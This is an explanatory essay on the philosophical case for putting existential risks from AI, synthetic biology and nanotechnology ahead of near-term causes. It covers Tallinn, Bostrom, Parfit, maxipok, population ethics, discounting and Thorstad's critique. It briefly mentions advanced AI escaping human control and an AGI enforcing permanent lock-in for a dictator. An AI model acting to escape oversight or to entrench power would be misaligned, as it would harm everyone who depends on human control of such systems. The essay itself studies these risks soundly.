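# The case for putting unlikely existential threats from AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology ahead of near-term concerns

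## The argument and the terms it uses

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Since about 2000, a small group of philosophers, scientists and technology founders has argued that reducing such risks should come before near-term concerns, meaning problems that harm people now or soon, such as malaria, poverty, or the bias and job losses that current AI systems cause. The risks they describe come mostly from technologies still in development. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might escape human control. Synthetic biology, the design and construction of living things, might let someone release a pathogen worse than any in nature. Molecular manufacturing, the proposed building of products atom by atom with programmable nanoscale machines, might be used to make new kinds of weapons. None of these catastrophes has happened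 and some may never happen, so people who want to prioritize them have to justify doing so.

Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who uses his fortune to reduce existential risk, gave a short version of that argument in a 2015 interview for John Brockman's website Edge. In the interview, *Existential Risk*, Tallinn calls himself "a convinced consequentialist", someone who judges actions by their outcomes. He says people have to model the consequences of their actions and then pick the ones with the best results. He pays special attention to areas where he expects his marginal impact (the difference that his own extra effort makes) to be highest. He grants that inequality and global warming are very important, but says he "couldn't make a significant difference in these areas". Krakovna (2015), in *Jaan Tallinn on existential risks*, reposted the statement that April with an introduction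 by the cosmologist Max Tegmark, who described Tallinn's aim as lowering the risk that humans "do something as stupid as go extinct due to poor planning".

Tallinn claims only that he could change little about global warming, not that it is a small problem. A donor with other skills or contacts could reason the same way and end up working on the climate. Tallinn also doesn't mention future generations in this passage, so someone who cares only about people now alive could accept all of it, provided that the risk is real and that money can reduce it.

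Afflictor's *As We Get More And More Powerful Technology, We Want To Think* reprints another part of the interview, in which Tallinn explains why he worries about technology in particular. He describes technology as neutral and says it has mostly done good because markets reward inventors whose products suit human values. That feedback weakens, he argues, when a technology becomes very powerful or is developed outside the market, for example in the military, and people then have to think ahead. He applies this argument to synthetic biology, AI and nanotechnology.

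Written out in general form, the case for priority has five premises and a conclusion:

1. An existential catastrophe would be far worse than other disasters.
2. The probability of such a catastrophe this century is not negligible.
3. Extra effort can lower that probability.
4. Few others are making the effort.
5. We should act on expected value even when the probabilities are small.
6. So this work comes before near-term concerns.

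Expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A rescue with a 50% chance of saving ten people and a 50% chance of saving nobody has an expected value of five lives. For existential risk, let *p* be the probability of catastrophe without some extra effort, *p′* the probability with it, and *L* the size of the loss. The expected gain from the effort is then (*p* − *p′*) × *L*. If the same money would bring a benefit *B* through near-term work, then under this argument the extra effort takes priority whenever (*p* − *p′*) × *L* is larger than *B*.

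Suppose, using invented figures, that a sum of money could either save 10,000 lives for certain if spent on malaria nets or lower the chance of human extinction from 10% to 9.999%. That reduction of 1 in 100,000, multiplied by the roughly 8 billion people now alive, gives 80,000 expected lives saved, eight times as many as the nets. If the money lowered the chance only to 9.9999%, the result would be 8,000 lives, and the nets would be the better choice. The choice therefore depends on a difference in risk that nobody can observe, unless *L* also includes future people, who would be so numerous that extinction work would win in both cases.

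The argument fails without premise 3. If extra effort changes nothing, the expected gain is zero however large *L* is, and if the effort backfires, for instance because research meant to make a technology safe also speeds its arrival, the gain is negative. Premise 2 can be much weaker, as long as *p* stays above zero. The value of *p* limits how much risk any effort can remove, but a reader who sets *p* at 0.1% instead of 10% may still reach the conclusion if *L* is large enough.

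Premise 1 has a stronger and a weaker version. On the stronger version, a catastrophe would deprive humanity of its whole future, which would be a far greater loss than the deaths of the people then alive. Several moral views conflict with this, as the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023) points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*. It is less clear that extinction is enormously bad on views that weigh only the interests of people who will exist anyway, or on views that put relieving suffering far above creating happiness. The weaker version counts only the deaths of everyone now alive, which would exceed the toll of any disaster on record. If the stronger version fails, the argument can still succeed with the weaker one, but only if *p* and the reduction in *p* are much larger.

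Premise 4 is more like supporting evidence than a necessary step in the argument. Funders often judge a cause by its importance (how large the problem is), tractability (how far extra effort reduces it) and neglectedness (how little effort it already gets). Neglect suggests that the cheapest useful work is still undone. But a crowded field may also contain an excellent next project, so the conclusion can hold even if premise 4 is false. A donor in Tallinn's position, who chooses by marginal impact, would then have to look harder for that project.

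Premise 5 matters only where probabilities are small. Most people would act on a 10% chance of death without any theory about how to treat tiny odds. But the premise can still matter when the risk, *p*, is large, because one donor's effect on it may be tiny.

The conclusion also has a modest form and an ambitious one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, held that existential risk would merit "very serious attention" even if its probability were only about 1%. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, made the stronger claim that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration whenever people act out of impersonal concern for humankind. A world that spends almost nothing on a danger might reasonably spend more on it without ranking it above malaria. Step 6 is the ambitious form, and a doubt about one premise may defeat it without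 defeating the modest form.

### The basic terms

Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk is still the usual starting point. He counts a risk as existential if the bad outcome would wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth, or would "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition excludes a global recession, moderate global warming and a world war with conventional weapons, however terrible, because humanity could eventually recover from them.

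Extinction risk, the risk that no humans survive, is narrower than existential risk. Greaves gives examples of existential catastrophes that leave people alive. A nuclear war or pandemic might reduce the survivors to subsistence, with no advanced civilisation ever returning. An oppressive regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support. She also shows that extinction needs a careful definition. Humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe, so only a premature end counts as a catastrophe. And if humans evolved into a different intelligent and sentient species, nothing of value would necessarily be lost. She suggests that the best definition in terms of extinction is the premature end of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth.

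Premature extinction is only one kind of existential catastrophe, so a consistent forecaster never gives it a higher probability than existential catastrophe as a whole. Two estimates that seem to conflict may be about different events.

Nobody can derive such estimates from past cases, because there are none. The figures are credences, or degrees of belief expressed as probabilities. Bostrom describes the relevant probability as roughly the credence that an ideally reasonable observer would assign on the evidence now available. He gives the example of a cave that may contain a hungry lion. Even if the cave is empty, it is unsafe for a visitor who cannot tell. Before the first atomic test, some people feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as the first existential risk that humans created, because the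 people who had to decide could not yet rule the disaster out. Tallinn cites the Manhattan Project's report on the question, LA-602, as the first solid piece of research on existential risk, and wants more reports like it.

In further extracts that the Cambridge Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) published as *Jaan Tallinn on thinking from first principles*, Tallinn warns against borrowing metaphors from other fields when judging how likely something is that has never happened. He recommends slow reasoning from first principles, as engineers had to do before anyone had flown to the moon. The comparison only partly supports him, because rocket engineers could test components and learn from failed launches, whereas a chain of reasoning about human extinction may contain a mistake that no experiment exposes.

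Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Strong longtermism holds that the long-run future matters most in our most important decisions. Both support the stronger version of premise 1, but neither is necessary for worrying about existential risk. The contrast between "near-term" and "long-term" causes can mislead, because some existential risks are also near in time if the people who worry about them are right. In 2012 the philosopher Huw Price recalled that Tallinn, when he felt gloomy, considered an accident with AI a likelier cause of his own death than heart disease or cancer. Anyone who believes that has a reason to act even if they don't care about later centuries.

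### How low is a low probability?

People on both sides describe the disasters as "low-probability", a phrase that covers very different numbers. Bostrom reported in 2013 that those who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%, though he conceded that such figures rest heavily on subjective judgement. A risk in that range, which includes the chance of rolling a six with one die, is low only in the sense that the disaster probably will not happen. A 10% chance that everyone now alive will die amounts to 800 million expected deaths.

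At 0.1%, or one in a thousand, the expected toll falls to 8 million deaths. People buy insurance against misfortunes about as rare, so a sceptic who thinks the 10% figure is a hundred times too high has not shown that the risk is negligible. But the lower figure does make it much harder for extinction work to beat the best near-term projects.

A one in a billion billion chance of killing all 8 billion people alive amounts to an expected loss of less than a hundred-millionth of one life, which no sensible person would consider in ordinary decisions. It matters only if the loss also includes an astronomical number of future lives. Bostrom uses a figure a hundred times smaller still, "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", to show how much even a tiny reduction in risk would be worth on his largest estimates of the future population.

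That last number is a reduction in risk, *p* − *p′*, whereas the 10–20% is the risk itself, *p*. Confusing the two causes much fruitless argument. A critic may complain that the case rests on absurdly small chances, and a supporter may reply that the chance of catastrophe is one in ten. Both can be right if the danger is large but the donor can reduce it only very slightly.

### Origins

Parts of the argument are decades older than the field. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an ultra-intelligent machine would set off an "intelligence explosion", an exponential rise in machine intelligence, as the University of Cambridge recalled when it introduced CSER in 2012. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that the destruction of mankind would be much worse than most people think, in a passage that Bostrom later quoted at length.

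Nanotechnology became a concern in the 1980s. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, K. Eric Drexler recalled that his book *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced the term nanotechnology for the physicist Richard Feynman's vision of tiny machines that make atomically precise products. The book promised abundance, but it also discussed machines that might copy themselves beyond control.

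Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, reread the book in 1999 and found its dangers greater than he had remembered. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for the magazine Wired, Joy (2000) grouped genetics, nanotechnology and robotics because their products could replicate themselves, so that one robot or organism could become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Joy argued that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and closely guarded information, but that knowledge alone might be enough for the new technologies, which would put mass destruction within reach of small groups. He cited the philosopher John Leslie's estimate of at least a 30% risk of human extinction. He also recalled that the physicists of 1945 had gone ahead with their atomic bomb test after a revised calculation put the danger of destroying the world at three in a million.

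After Joy's personal warning, Bostrom's 2002 paper defined existential risks and classified risks by scope, intensity and probability. It also explained why ordinary risk management might fail. Societies have learned to handle fires, epidemics and accidents by trial and error, but an existential disaster would leave no chance to try again. Bostrom's rough ranking of the ways humanity might suddenly die out put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, badly programmed superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) fourth and an engineered pathogen fifth. He offered the order as a basis for discussion, but he thought it misguided to put the overall probability of existential disaster below 25%.

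A year later the cosmologist Martin Rees brought the subject to general readers with *Our Final Century* (2003), which catalogued threats that accelerating science might bring. Price writes in *My Route to Existential Risk* that biotechnology gets the most attention in Rees's work. Institutions followed, including Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (2005–2024), which Bostrom directed.

The Cambridge centre grew out of a chance meeting in a Danish taxi between Tallinn and Price, who was about to take up a chair of philosophy at Cambridge. Price later introduced Tallinn to Rees, and in June 2012 the three announced a joint project on risks from AI, biotechnology, nanotechnology and extreme climate change. Kurzweil Library's *The Cambridge Project for Existential Risk* (2012) quotes the founders as saying that the seriousness of these risks is hard to assess, and that this difficulty is itself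 a cause for concern, given the stakes. Such uncertainty is a good reason to study a risk, but a much weaker reason to rank it above a disease whose death toll is already known.

In November the University of Cambridge publicised the proposal for CSER, and Associated Press' *Cambridge to study technology's risk to humans* (2012) reported that the centre would launch the next year. Price asked for "a little of our intellectual resources" to shift some probability from bad outcomes to good ones, which is far less than step 6 demands. He also feared that serious researchers would avoid the subject because it seemed like science fiction, and he thought this neglect was a further danger.

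Tallinn and Tegmark founded the Future of Life Institute in 2014 with Viktoriya Krakovna, Anthony Aguirre and Meia Chita-Tegmark. Its research programme began in 2015 with $10 million from Elon Musk, and the first round of grants gave about $7 million to 37 projects. Tallinn has also invested in companies that build advanced AI, and Manifold's *AI Billionaire on Existential Risk* lists DeepMind and Anthropic among his early investments.

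## The claim that losing the future is the greatest loss

Parfit made the best-known case for the stronger version of premise 1, which holds that the lost future matters more than the deaths. He compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Few people doubt that peace is the best and extinction the worst. Parfit asked whether the difference in value between peace and the 99% war is larger or smaller than the difference between the 99% war and extinction.

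Measured by deaths, the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of people is larger than the difference between that war and extinction. With 8 billion people alive, the war would kill 7.92 billion, and killing the survivors would add 80 million. Parfit expected most people to answer this way, but he thought they were wrong. In the passage Bostrom quotes, he points out that the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years, whereas civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history lasted a day, everything so far would fit into a fraction of a second (about four-tenths, for a civilisation 5,000 years old). The survivors of the 99% war and their descendants could live through the rest of that history, but extinction would end it.

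Parfit's comparison assumes that the survivors of the 99% war recover. If they never rebuilt, as in Greaves's example of a war that permanently reduces people to subsistence, the 99% war would also destroy most of what Parfit valued in the future, and extinction would be worse by a much smaller margin.

### How people judge the comparison

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to the public. They replaced the nuclear war with an unspecified catastrophe and lowered its death toll from 99% to 80% of people, to make recovery more believable. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who ranked "no catastrophe" best and extinction worst then said which difference between successive outcomes was greater. In the British control group, 213 people gave that ranking, and only 50 of them (23%) thought the difference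 between 80% and 100% dying was greater. Most chose the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying, as Parfit had predicted.

Other groups saw altered versions. In one, the catastrophe struck zebras instead of people. In another, it made people sterile without killing them. A third group was reminded to consider the long-term consequences. A fourth, given the utopia version, read that humanity, unless it went extinct, would enjoy a very long future "better than today in every conceivable way". The researchers repeated the whole experiment with Americans, and ran the control and utopia versions with Oxford students and with people who had named existential risk as their most important cause. The table gives the percentage in each group who judged the step from 80% to 100% to be the larger.

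| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Existential-risk supporters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 23 | 19 | 37 | 86 |
| Zebras | 44 | 35 | – | – |
| Sterilisation | 47 | 29 | – | – |
| Reminder of the long term | 50 | 39 | – | – |
| Utopia | 77 | 67 | 77 | 95 |

Schubert and colleagues conclude that people focus on the victims and neglect what would come afterwards. The zebra and sterilisation results fit that explanation, since both versions make participants think less about people being killed, although the American sterilisation result fell just short of statistical significance. The utopia result is harder to interpret because participants read that humanity would recover and that the future would be wonderful. Most of them therefore accepted Parfit's conclusion after being given his premises and a much rosier future than he described. In a separate American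 sample, people expected the future to be only about as good as the present.

Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) followed up with surveys in the United States and China, reported in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, but did not repeat the three-way comparison. Between 66% and 70% of participants called extinction within a century bad, and most of the rest called it neither good nor bad. When 251 Americans ranked eight social issues, preventing extinction came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. But in another American sample, which considered the issue on its own, 63% agreed that preventing extinction should be the very highest priority of governments and society.

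Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's minds by giving one group 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice problems, and telling its members to apply the method to the questions that followed. The training did not change how much priority people gave to extinction. Perhaps they had not learned to apply the method to a new subject, or already reasoned in roughly that way. A survey can't show whether Parfit was right, but these results suggest that his conclusion is not common sense and that its defenders have to argue for it.

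### Bostrom's calculation and the rule he draws from it

Bostrom estimates the loss in his 2013 paper. Following Parfit, he assumes that the Earth stays habitable for a billion years, and adds that at least a billion people could live on it sustainably. That gives 10^18 person-years, or 10^16 (ten million billion) lives of about a hundred years each.

Suppose a project cuts the risk of extinction by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 1 in 100 million, or 10^−8. Its expected value is 10^−8 × 10^16 = 10^8, or 100 million lives. If we count only the 8 billion people now alive, its expected value is 80 lives.

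Bostrom calls 10^16 the most conservative of his estimates because it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers, which would raise the total to 10^52 lives or more. But the figure also assumes that humanity, after escaping one catastrophe, will survive the full billion years. That is a large assumption, since a later catastrophe could also cause extinction.

*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021) offers a lower figure. In its smallest scenario, humanity lasts a million years, about as long as a typical mammal species, with 10 billion lives per century, or 10^14 lives in all. The tiny cut in risk would then be worth a million lives. The paper also estimates that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so it would take $4 billion worth of nets to do as much good. Matching the 80 lives saved among people now alive would take only $320,000 worth.

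These comparisons depend on moral assumptions, which Bostrom states openly. He assumes that a person's life usually has significant positive value and that these values add up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that the value of a life does not depend on when it is lived or on whether the person already exists. He says he could relax these assumptions, but he works only with the simplest case.

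From there Bostrom reaches maxipok, his rule of thumb that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding catastrophe and *V* the value of the future if humanity avoids it, and count a catastrophic future as worth roughly nothing. The expected value of the future is then *P* × *V*. If *V* is enormous and nothing we do changes it much, the best action is whichever one makes *P* highest. Bostrom recommends the rule as an aid to setting priorities but does not treat it as absolute, since people have other moral aims besides preventing existential catastrophe.

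Maxipok is easy to confuse with maximin, an older rule for choosing under uncertainty, under which people pick the action whose worst possible result is least bad. Bostrom explains that maximin fails here because no action removes existential risk entirely. A physical catastrophe that began in a distant galaxy, for example, might destroy the Earth without warning. Extinction is therefore a possible result of every action, so following maximin would mean doing whatever is most enjoyable if the end is near, or, as he puts it, we should all "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". Maxipok avoids this result because it depends on how likely the end is.

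### Do future lives add up, and would they be good?

Bostrom's sum requires a million lives to count a million times as much as one. Average utilitarians reject this because they judge a world by how well off its inhabitants are on average, so a larger population with the same quality of life is no better. They may still regret extinction if later people would have been happier than those who have lived so far, but their calculation doesn't include the factor of 10^16.

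Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, examine how much the scale of the future matters on views of this kind. The answer depends largely on how many beings exist whatever we do. Suppose there are *N* of them with average welfare *w*, and we add *n* people with welfare *w′*. The average changes by *n*(*w′* − *w*)/(*N* + *n*). When *N* is far larger than *n*, this is nearly proportional to *n*, so adding twice as many happy people does almost twice as much good, much as it would on a view that adds up everyone's welfare. However, the roughly 100 billion humans who have lived so far are far fewer than 10^16 future people, so the argument needs an enormous population of past animals, or of beings elsewhere in the universe.

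Other philosophers deny that many weak claims can add up to outweigh one strong claim. They hold, for example, that no number of headaches is as bad as one death. Heikkinen, in a working paper from Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, argues that the choice between spending on the future and concentrating on the present may depend on this dispute. A child who will die of malaria without a net has a very strong claim to help. A cut in extinction risk of 1 in 100 million improves each future person's prospects only minutely, and someone who refuses to add up such improvements will choose the child. But this refusal is hard to reconcile with common views about public health. Most of us think agencies are sometimes right to spend money reducing a small risk for millions of people, as they often do, when they could have used it to rescue an identifiable person in danger.

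Another question is whether future lives would be good. In *On the prospects of longtermism*, Persson and Savulescu (2024) grant MacAskill's point that people sometimes help others for its own sake but rarely harm them for its own sake. They reply that harming is easier than helping, so accidents are more likely to hurt than to help, and people who pursue their own interests tend to harm others along the way. This makes *V* uncertain, though it does not show that the future would be bad overall. If *V* were negative, then by Bostrom's own method every project that made survival more likely would do harm.

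### Possible people

On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone who exists or will exist anyway. If humanity dies out, the 10^16 people in Bostrom's sum never exist, so their absence is worse for nobody. Extinction is still terrible for those it kills, but the larger loss that Parfit described no longer counts. Bostrom's project would then save about 80 lives instead of 100 million.

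Many people also think that parents have a strong reason not to conceive a child who would live only in agony, but no matching reason to conceive one who would be happy. If miserable lives count against the far future and happy lives count for nothing, then any future that contains some misery is worse than an empty one. Defenders of this asymmetry can avoid that alarming result by allowing happiness to offset suffering, but they still have no reason to want a populous future. On their view, creating a mostly happy life would be permissible but never a duty.

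The public seems to have no settled view on whether the world gets better if a happy person comes into existence. When Schubert and colleagues asked Americans, the average answer was 4.45 on a seven-point scale with a midpoint of 4. *The New Moral Mathematics*, in Boston Review, objects that MacAskill's premises sound simple, but his conclusion that we should want a big future civilisation depends on contentious claims about population ethics.

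Greaves and MacAskill reply that strong longtermism does not need those claims. As Southan (2022) summarises their argument, we can suppose that the future population will be large and roughly the same size whatever we do, and ask how to raise its average well-being. This does not require believing that creating extra people is good. People who accept the asymmetry can also agree, since on their view preventing misery among billions of future people matters a great deal.

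The reply is a better defense of longtermism than of giving priority to extinction risk. Someone who accepts it has a reason to improve the institutions or values that later generations will inherit. It does not give them the same reason to prevent extinction, which would stop those generations from existing rather than lower their well-being.

Strict person-affecting views, which hold that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for someone in particular, face what philosophers call the non-identity problem. A major policy changes who meets whom and when they have children. After a few centuries, the people alive under one policy would be entirely different from those who would have lived under another, so the choice of policy doesn't make any of them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. On the strict view, we therefore do nothing wrong to the people of the year 2500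 by leaving them a ruined climate, provided that their lives are still worth living. Few people can accept that conclusion, which is a good reason to doubt the strict view. But someone can reject the strict view and still deny that we have a reason to bring more people into existence.

Some philosophers think extinction would be bad even if nobody missed out on a life, because something valuable, humanity as such, would end. *'Humanity'* (Finneron-Burns, 2024) discusses the work of Johann Frick, who imagines a series of generations that know nothing of one another and each start from scratch. The species survives, he writes, but much of what we mean by humanity is lost. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why Prevent Human Extinction?*, rejects such additional values. He finds them more plausible at first sight, but argues that they produce conflicts their defenders cannot resolve, and he prefers to rest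 the case on the welfare of future people alone. The value of humanity as such need not grow with the number of people, so it does not justify multiplying by 10^16.

### The date of a life

Bostrom's sum counts a life a million years from now as much as a life today. Someone with a pure time preference, who cares less about a benefit just because it comes later, will get a much smaller total. If the population stays at a billion, as Bostrom assumes, and each year counts 1% less than the year before, the weights of all future years add up to about 100. The whole future is then worth 100 billion person-years, or a billion 100-year lives, which is fewer than the number of people now alive. The project that cut extinction risk by 1 in 100 million would save 10 future lives instead of 100 million.

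Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley answer in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* (2021) that the moral importance of an event does not depend on when it happens. If a Roman 2,000 years ago had discounted future deaths at 1% a year, one death in the Roman Empire would have mattered more to him than 500 million deaths today. A Roman who reasoned this way would seem to have made a moral mistake.

A very low discount rate weakens the longtermist argument much less. If the weight of each year fell by a thousandth of 1%, the future would still count for a trillion lives, and the same project would save 10,000 of them. So a critic who wants discounting to defeat the argument has to defend a substantial rate, the kind that gives the absurd result about the Roman.

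People may also discount the future because it might never arrive. In the economic model of *The Paradox of Doom* (2025), the danger of human extinction always makes people more impatient, since it is better to consume early if everything may soon end. The danger of an individual's own death has a weaker effect, because people can partly make up for it by having children. A constant 1% yearly chance of extinction shrinks the expected future just as much as a 1% time preference. Even someone who values every century equally has to accept this discount, because it reflects a lower probability that later lives will happen at all.

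### Duties to the living

If all of Bostrom's assumptions are true, extinction is by far the worst outcome, but it does not yet follow that we must put preventing it first. Most people think that parents may favour their own children, that promises bind even when breaking them would do slightly more good, and perhaps that we owe more to people who are suffering now than to people who may never be born.

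Greaves and MacAskill therefore defend two claims. Their axiological claim, about value, is that in the most important decisions people face today, the best options do far more good after about a century than before it. Their deontic claim is that we *ought* to choose accordingly. They think this follows from the first claim on any plausible moral theory, including theories on which consequences are not all that matters, because ordinary duties and permissions carry less weight as the stakes rise. Similarly, Greaves and colleagues end their chapter on long-term thinking by arguing that the benefits of such work are so large, and the personal sacrifices so small by comparison, that we are morally required to do it.

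That is a good answer to a rich donor who would prefer to keep the money, since the donor bears the cost, but it is weaker as an answer to someone speaking for a child who may die because the donor did not buy a malaria net. Greaves and MacAskill measure every benefit against a baseline in which the money is wasted. On that baseline, funding extinction research harms no child, because the child would have gone without a net anyway. Anyone who believes we have a duty to rescue people in present danger will reject that baseline and want to know how large the stakes must be before the duty no longer applies.

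Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the standard case for longtermism may be more robust for institutions than for individuals. A foundation, for example, has no children to favour, but a government does have citizens, who may reasonably claim that it should protect them first.

In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish a minimal longtermism, which concerns a few risks and a few decisions at present levels of spending, from an expansive one, which would govern nearly all our choices even after society had invested heavily in the long term. They think the standard arguments establish only the minimal form. Someone could accept all of Bostrom's calculation and still think that, once the best long-term projects were funded, the next dollar should go to fighting malaria.

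### An objection from inside longtermism

*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) accepts that the far future should dominate our most important decisions, but rejects maxipok. As the derivation above showed, the rule works only if our actions hardly change *V*, the value of the future if humanity survives. MacAskill and Assadi think we may be able to change *V* a great deal.

They divide the impact of any action *x* into two terms. Let *P* be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and *K* the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. The subscript *x* marks the values if we take the action, and *b* marks the values on a baseline where we waste the time or money. With the value of a catastrophic future set at zero, the impact is:

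(*Pₓ* − *P_b*) × *K_b* + *Pₓ* × (*Kₓ* − *K_b*)

They call the term before the plus sign the existential impact, which measures the good done by making survival more likely. They call the other term the trajectory impact, which measures how much better or worse the action makes the future, given survival. Under maxipok, only existential impact counts.

Their example is a world in which terrorists could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. Governments can form a strong world government, which would cut this risk of extinction from 1% to 0%. It would also lock in more authoritarian control and less cultural and moral diversity, lowering the value of civilisation by 5% at all later times. Suppose *K_b*, the value of the future if civilisation survives without the world government, is 100. The existential impact is then (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1, and the trajectory impact is 1 × (95 −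 100) = −5, so the world government makes the future worse by 4 points. Under Maxipok, governments should still form it, because it makes survival more likely.

The verdict depends on the size of the terrorist risk and on how long the oppression would last. If the terrorists posed a risk above 5%, the world government would be worth having. If the oppression ended after a million years of a billion-year future, the loss would be about 0.005% of the total, which would be well worth accepting to remove a 1% risk of extinction.

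Maxipok would be safe if nearly all possible futures were either close to worthless or close to the best achievable, and if nothing we did could lead to a future in between. MacAskill and Assadi call this assumption Dichotomy. Bostrom has acknowledged that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall into these two groups, and he has suggested that many sufficiently good civilisations would move towards the best path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator who controlled the world might learn what is morally right and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.

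MacAskill and Assadi consider two further defences of Dichotomy. The first is that value may have an upper limit, which any decent society that survives would come close to. But they doubt that badness has a limit, since a solar system full of suffering would be worse if it were ten times larger. If badness has no limit, bad futures would differ enormously from one another. The second defence is that the best use of matter and energy may produce thousands of times more value than ordinary uses, so that every society that fails to find it achieves almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this, but they argue that Dichotomy would fail even if it were true. If different groups divided up the galaxy, those who made the best use of their resources might control a fifth of it or four-fifths, and the value of the future would vary with their share.

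A defender of maxipok can still argue that everything short of existential catastrophe fades in time. Empires fall and ideologies die out, so a loss of 5% is unlikely to last for a billion years. MacAskill and Assadi answer that people could soon make institutions permanent with artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with abilities as broad as a human's. An AGI assigned to enforce a constitution could copy itself exactly, keep backups in many places and check later versions against the original. They also think that a group settled around another star could defend itself against much stronger attackers, so the first division of space might last indefinitely. They judge lock-in of this kind at least as likely this century as extinction. No track record supports that judgement, but none supports a forecast of extinction either, so defenders of maxipok can't easily reject it for that reason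 alone.

*Against Maxipok*, a short version of the paper that Forethought also published, proposes that longtermists take on a wider class of "grand challenges". These are events where our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. They include the rights of digital minds, the ownership of resources in space and the distribution of power over AI. Under this proposal, a donor who works to prevent extinction has to ask what kind of world each project would leave to the survivors. The proposal gives donors no new reason to buy malaria nets, since MacAskill and Assadi still judge priorities by their effects on the far future.

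## Whether the arithmetic of future lives holds up

Bostrom's total of 10^16 future lives includes everyone the Earth could support over a billion years. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, a working paper that the journal Ethics later published, the philosopher David Thorstad (2023) accepts Bostrom's moral assumptions for the sake of argument but doubts that so many people will ever live. He argues that longtermists miscalculate by using cumulative risk instead of period risk, leaving out background risk, and assuming a population far larger than demographers expect. To keep his models simple, he treats every existential catastrophe as extinction.

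### Surviving ten million centuries

Period risk is the chance of catastrophe in one period, such as a century, and cumulative risk is the chance of at least one catastrophe over many periods. If the risk in every century is *r*, humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r* and *N* centuries with probability (1 − *r*)^*N*. The cumulative risk is therefore:

1 − (1 − *r*)^*N*

If the risk of extinction stays at 20% a century, humanity has about an 11% chance of surviving ten centuries and about a 1 in 5 billion chance of surviving a hundred, which is still far short of the ten million centuries in Bostrom's billion years.

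Bostrom values a cut in risk of 10^−8 at 100 million lives. Thorstad points out that this multiplication works only if the cut applies to cumulative risk, so that it adds a 10^−8 chance of all 10^16 lives. Humanity's chance of lasting the full billion years must then be at least 10^−8. Setting (1 − *r*)^*N* equal to 10^−8, with *N* at ten million, shows that the risk per century can be at most about 1.8 in a million. (The working paper prints 1.6 in a million, which doesn't affect the argument.) Many longtermists put the risk this century at 15–20%, roughly a hundred thousand times higher. The cut may therefore be far larger than it looks, and most of it would have to happen in centuries that people alive today can do little to affect.

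Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six, replied to Thorstad's *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. He objects to the word "mistakes" because he thinks Thorstad has only proposed different assumptions about the future. He agrees that surviving a billion years requires a very low risk, but says that Bostrom's project only has to help humanity through the present danger, since the risk may later fall for other reasons. Ord thinks a small chance of such a fall would be enough, "say 1 in 1 million", and his own guess is much higher. He cites the nautilus, which has survived for 500 million years, as evidence that risks this low occur.

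Ord is right about what the project has to achieve, but a one-in-a-million chance of a safe future is too low if we use Bostrom's smallest estimate. At that chance, the expected number of future lives falls from 10^16 to 10^10, and the same cut in risk would save 100 future lives instead of 100 million. That is hardly more than the 80 it would be expected to save among people alive now. For the future to dominate the calculation, a safe future must be much more likely than one in a million or contain far more than 10^16 people.

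### The price of a year of life

Thorstad also applies his corrections to a published cost estimate. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) calculates what it would cost to save a year of life by making an extinction-level pandemic less likely. Its formula is *C*/(*N* × *L* × *R*), where *C* is the cost, *N* is the number of such catastrophes expected in a century, *L* is the number of life-years lost in one, and *R* is the fraction of the risk that the money removes.

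They set *C*, the cost, at $250 billion, the rough price of bringing the world's human and animal health systems up to minimum international standards and keeping them there for a century. They assumed this would remove only 1% of the extinction risk, since anyone trying to kill everybody would probably design the pathogen to defeat medicine. For *L*, the number of future life-years, they took a population of 10 billion lasting 1.6 million years, about the lifespan of a mammal species, and rounded the result to 10^16.

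The highest value for *N*, 0.02, comes from an informal survey at a 2008 Oxford conference, where the median answer was a 2% chance that an engineered pandemic would cause extinction by 2100. With that value, the project saves 0.02 × 10^16 × 0.01 life-years, or 2 trillion, at $0.125 each. Thorstad's benchmark for the best global health work is about $100 per life-year.

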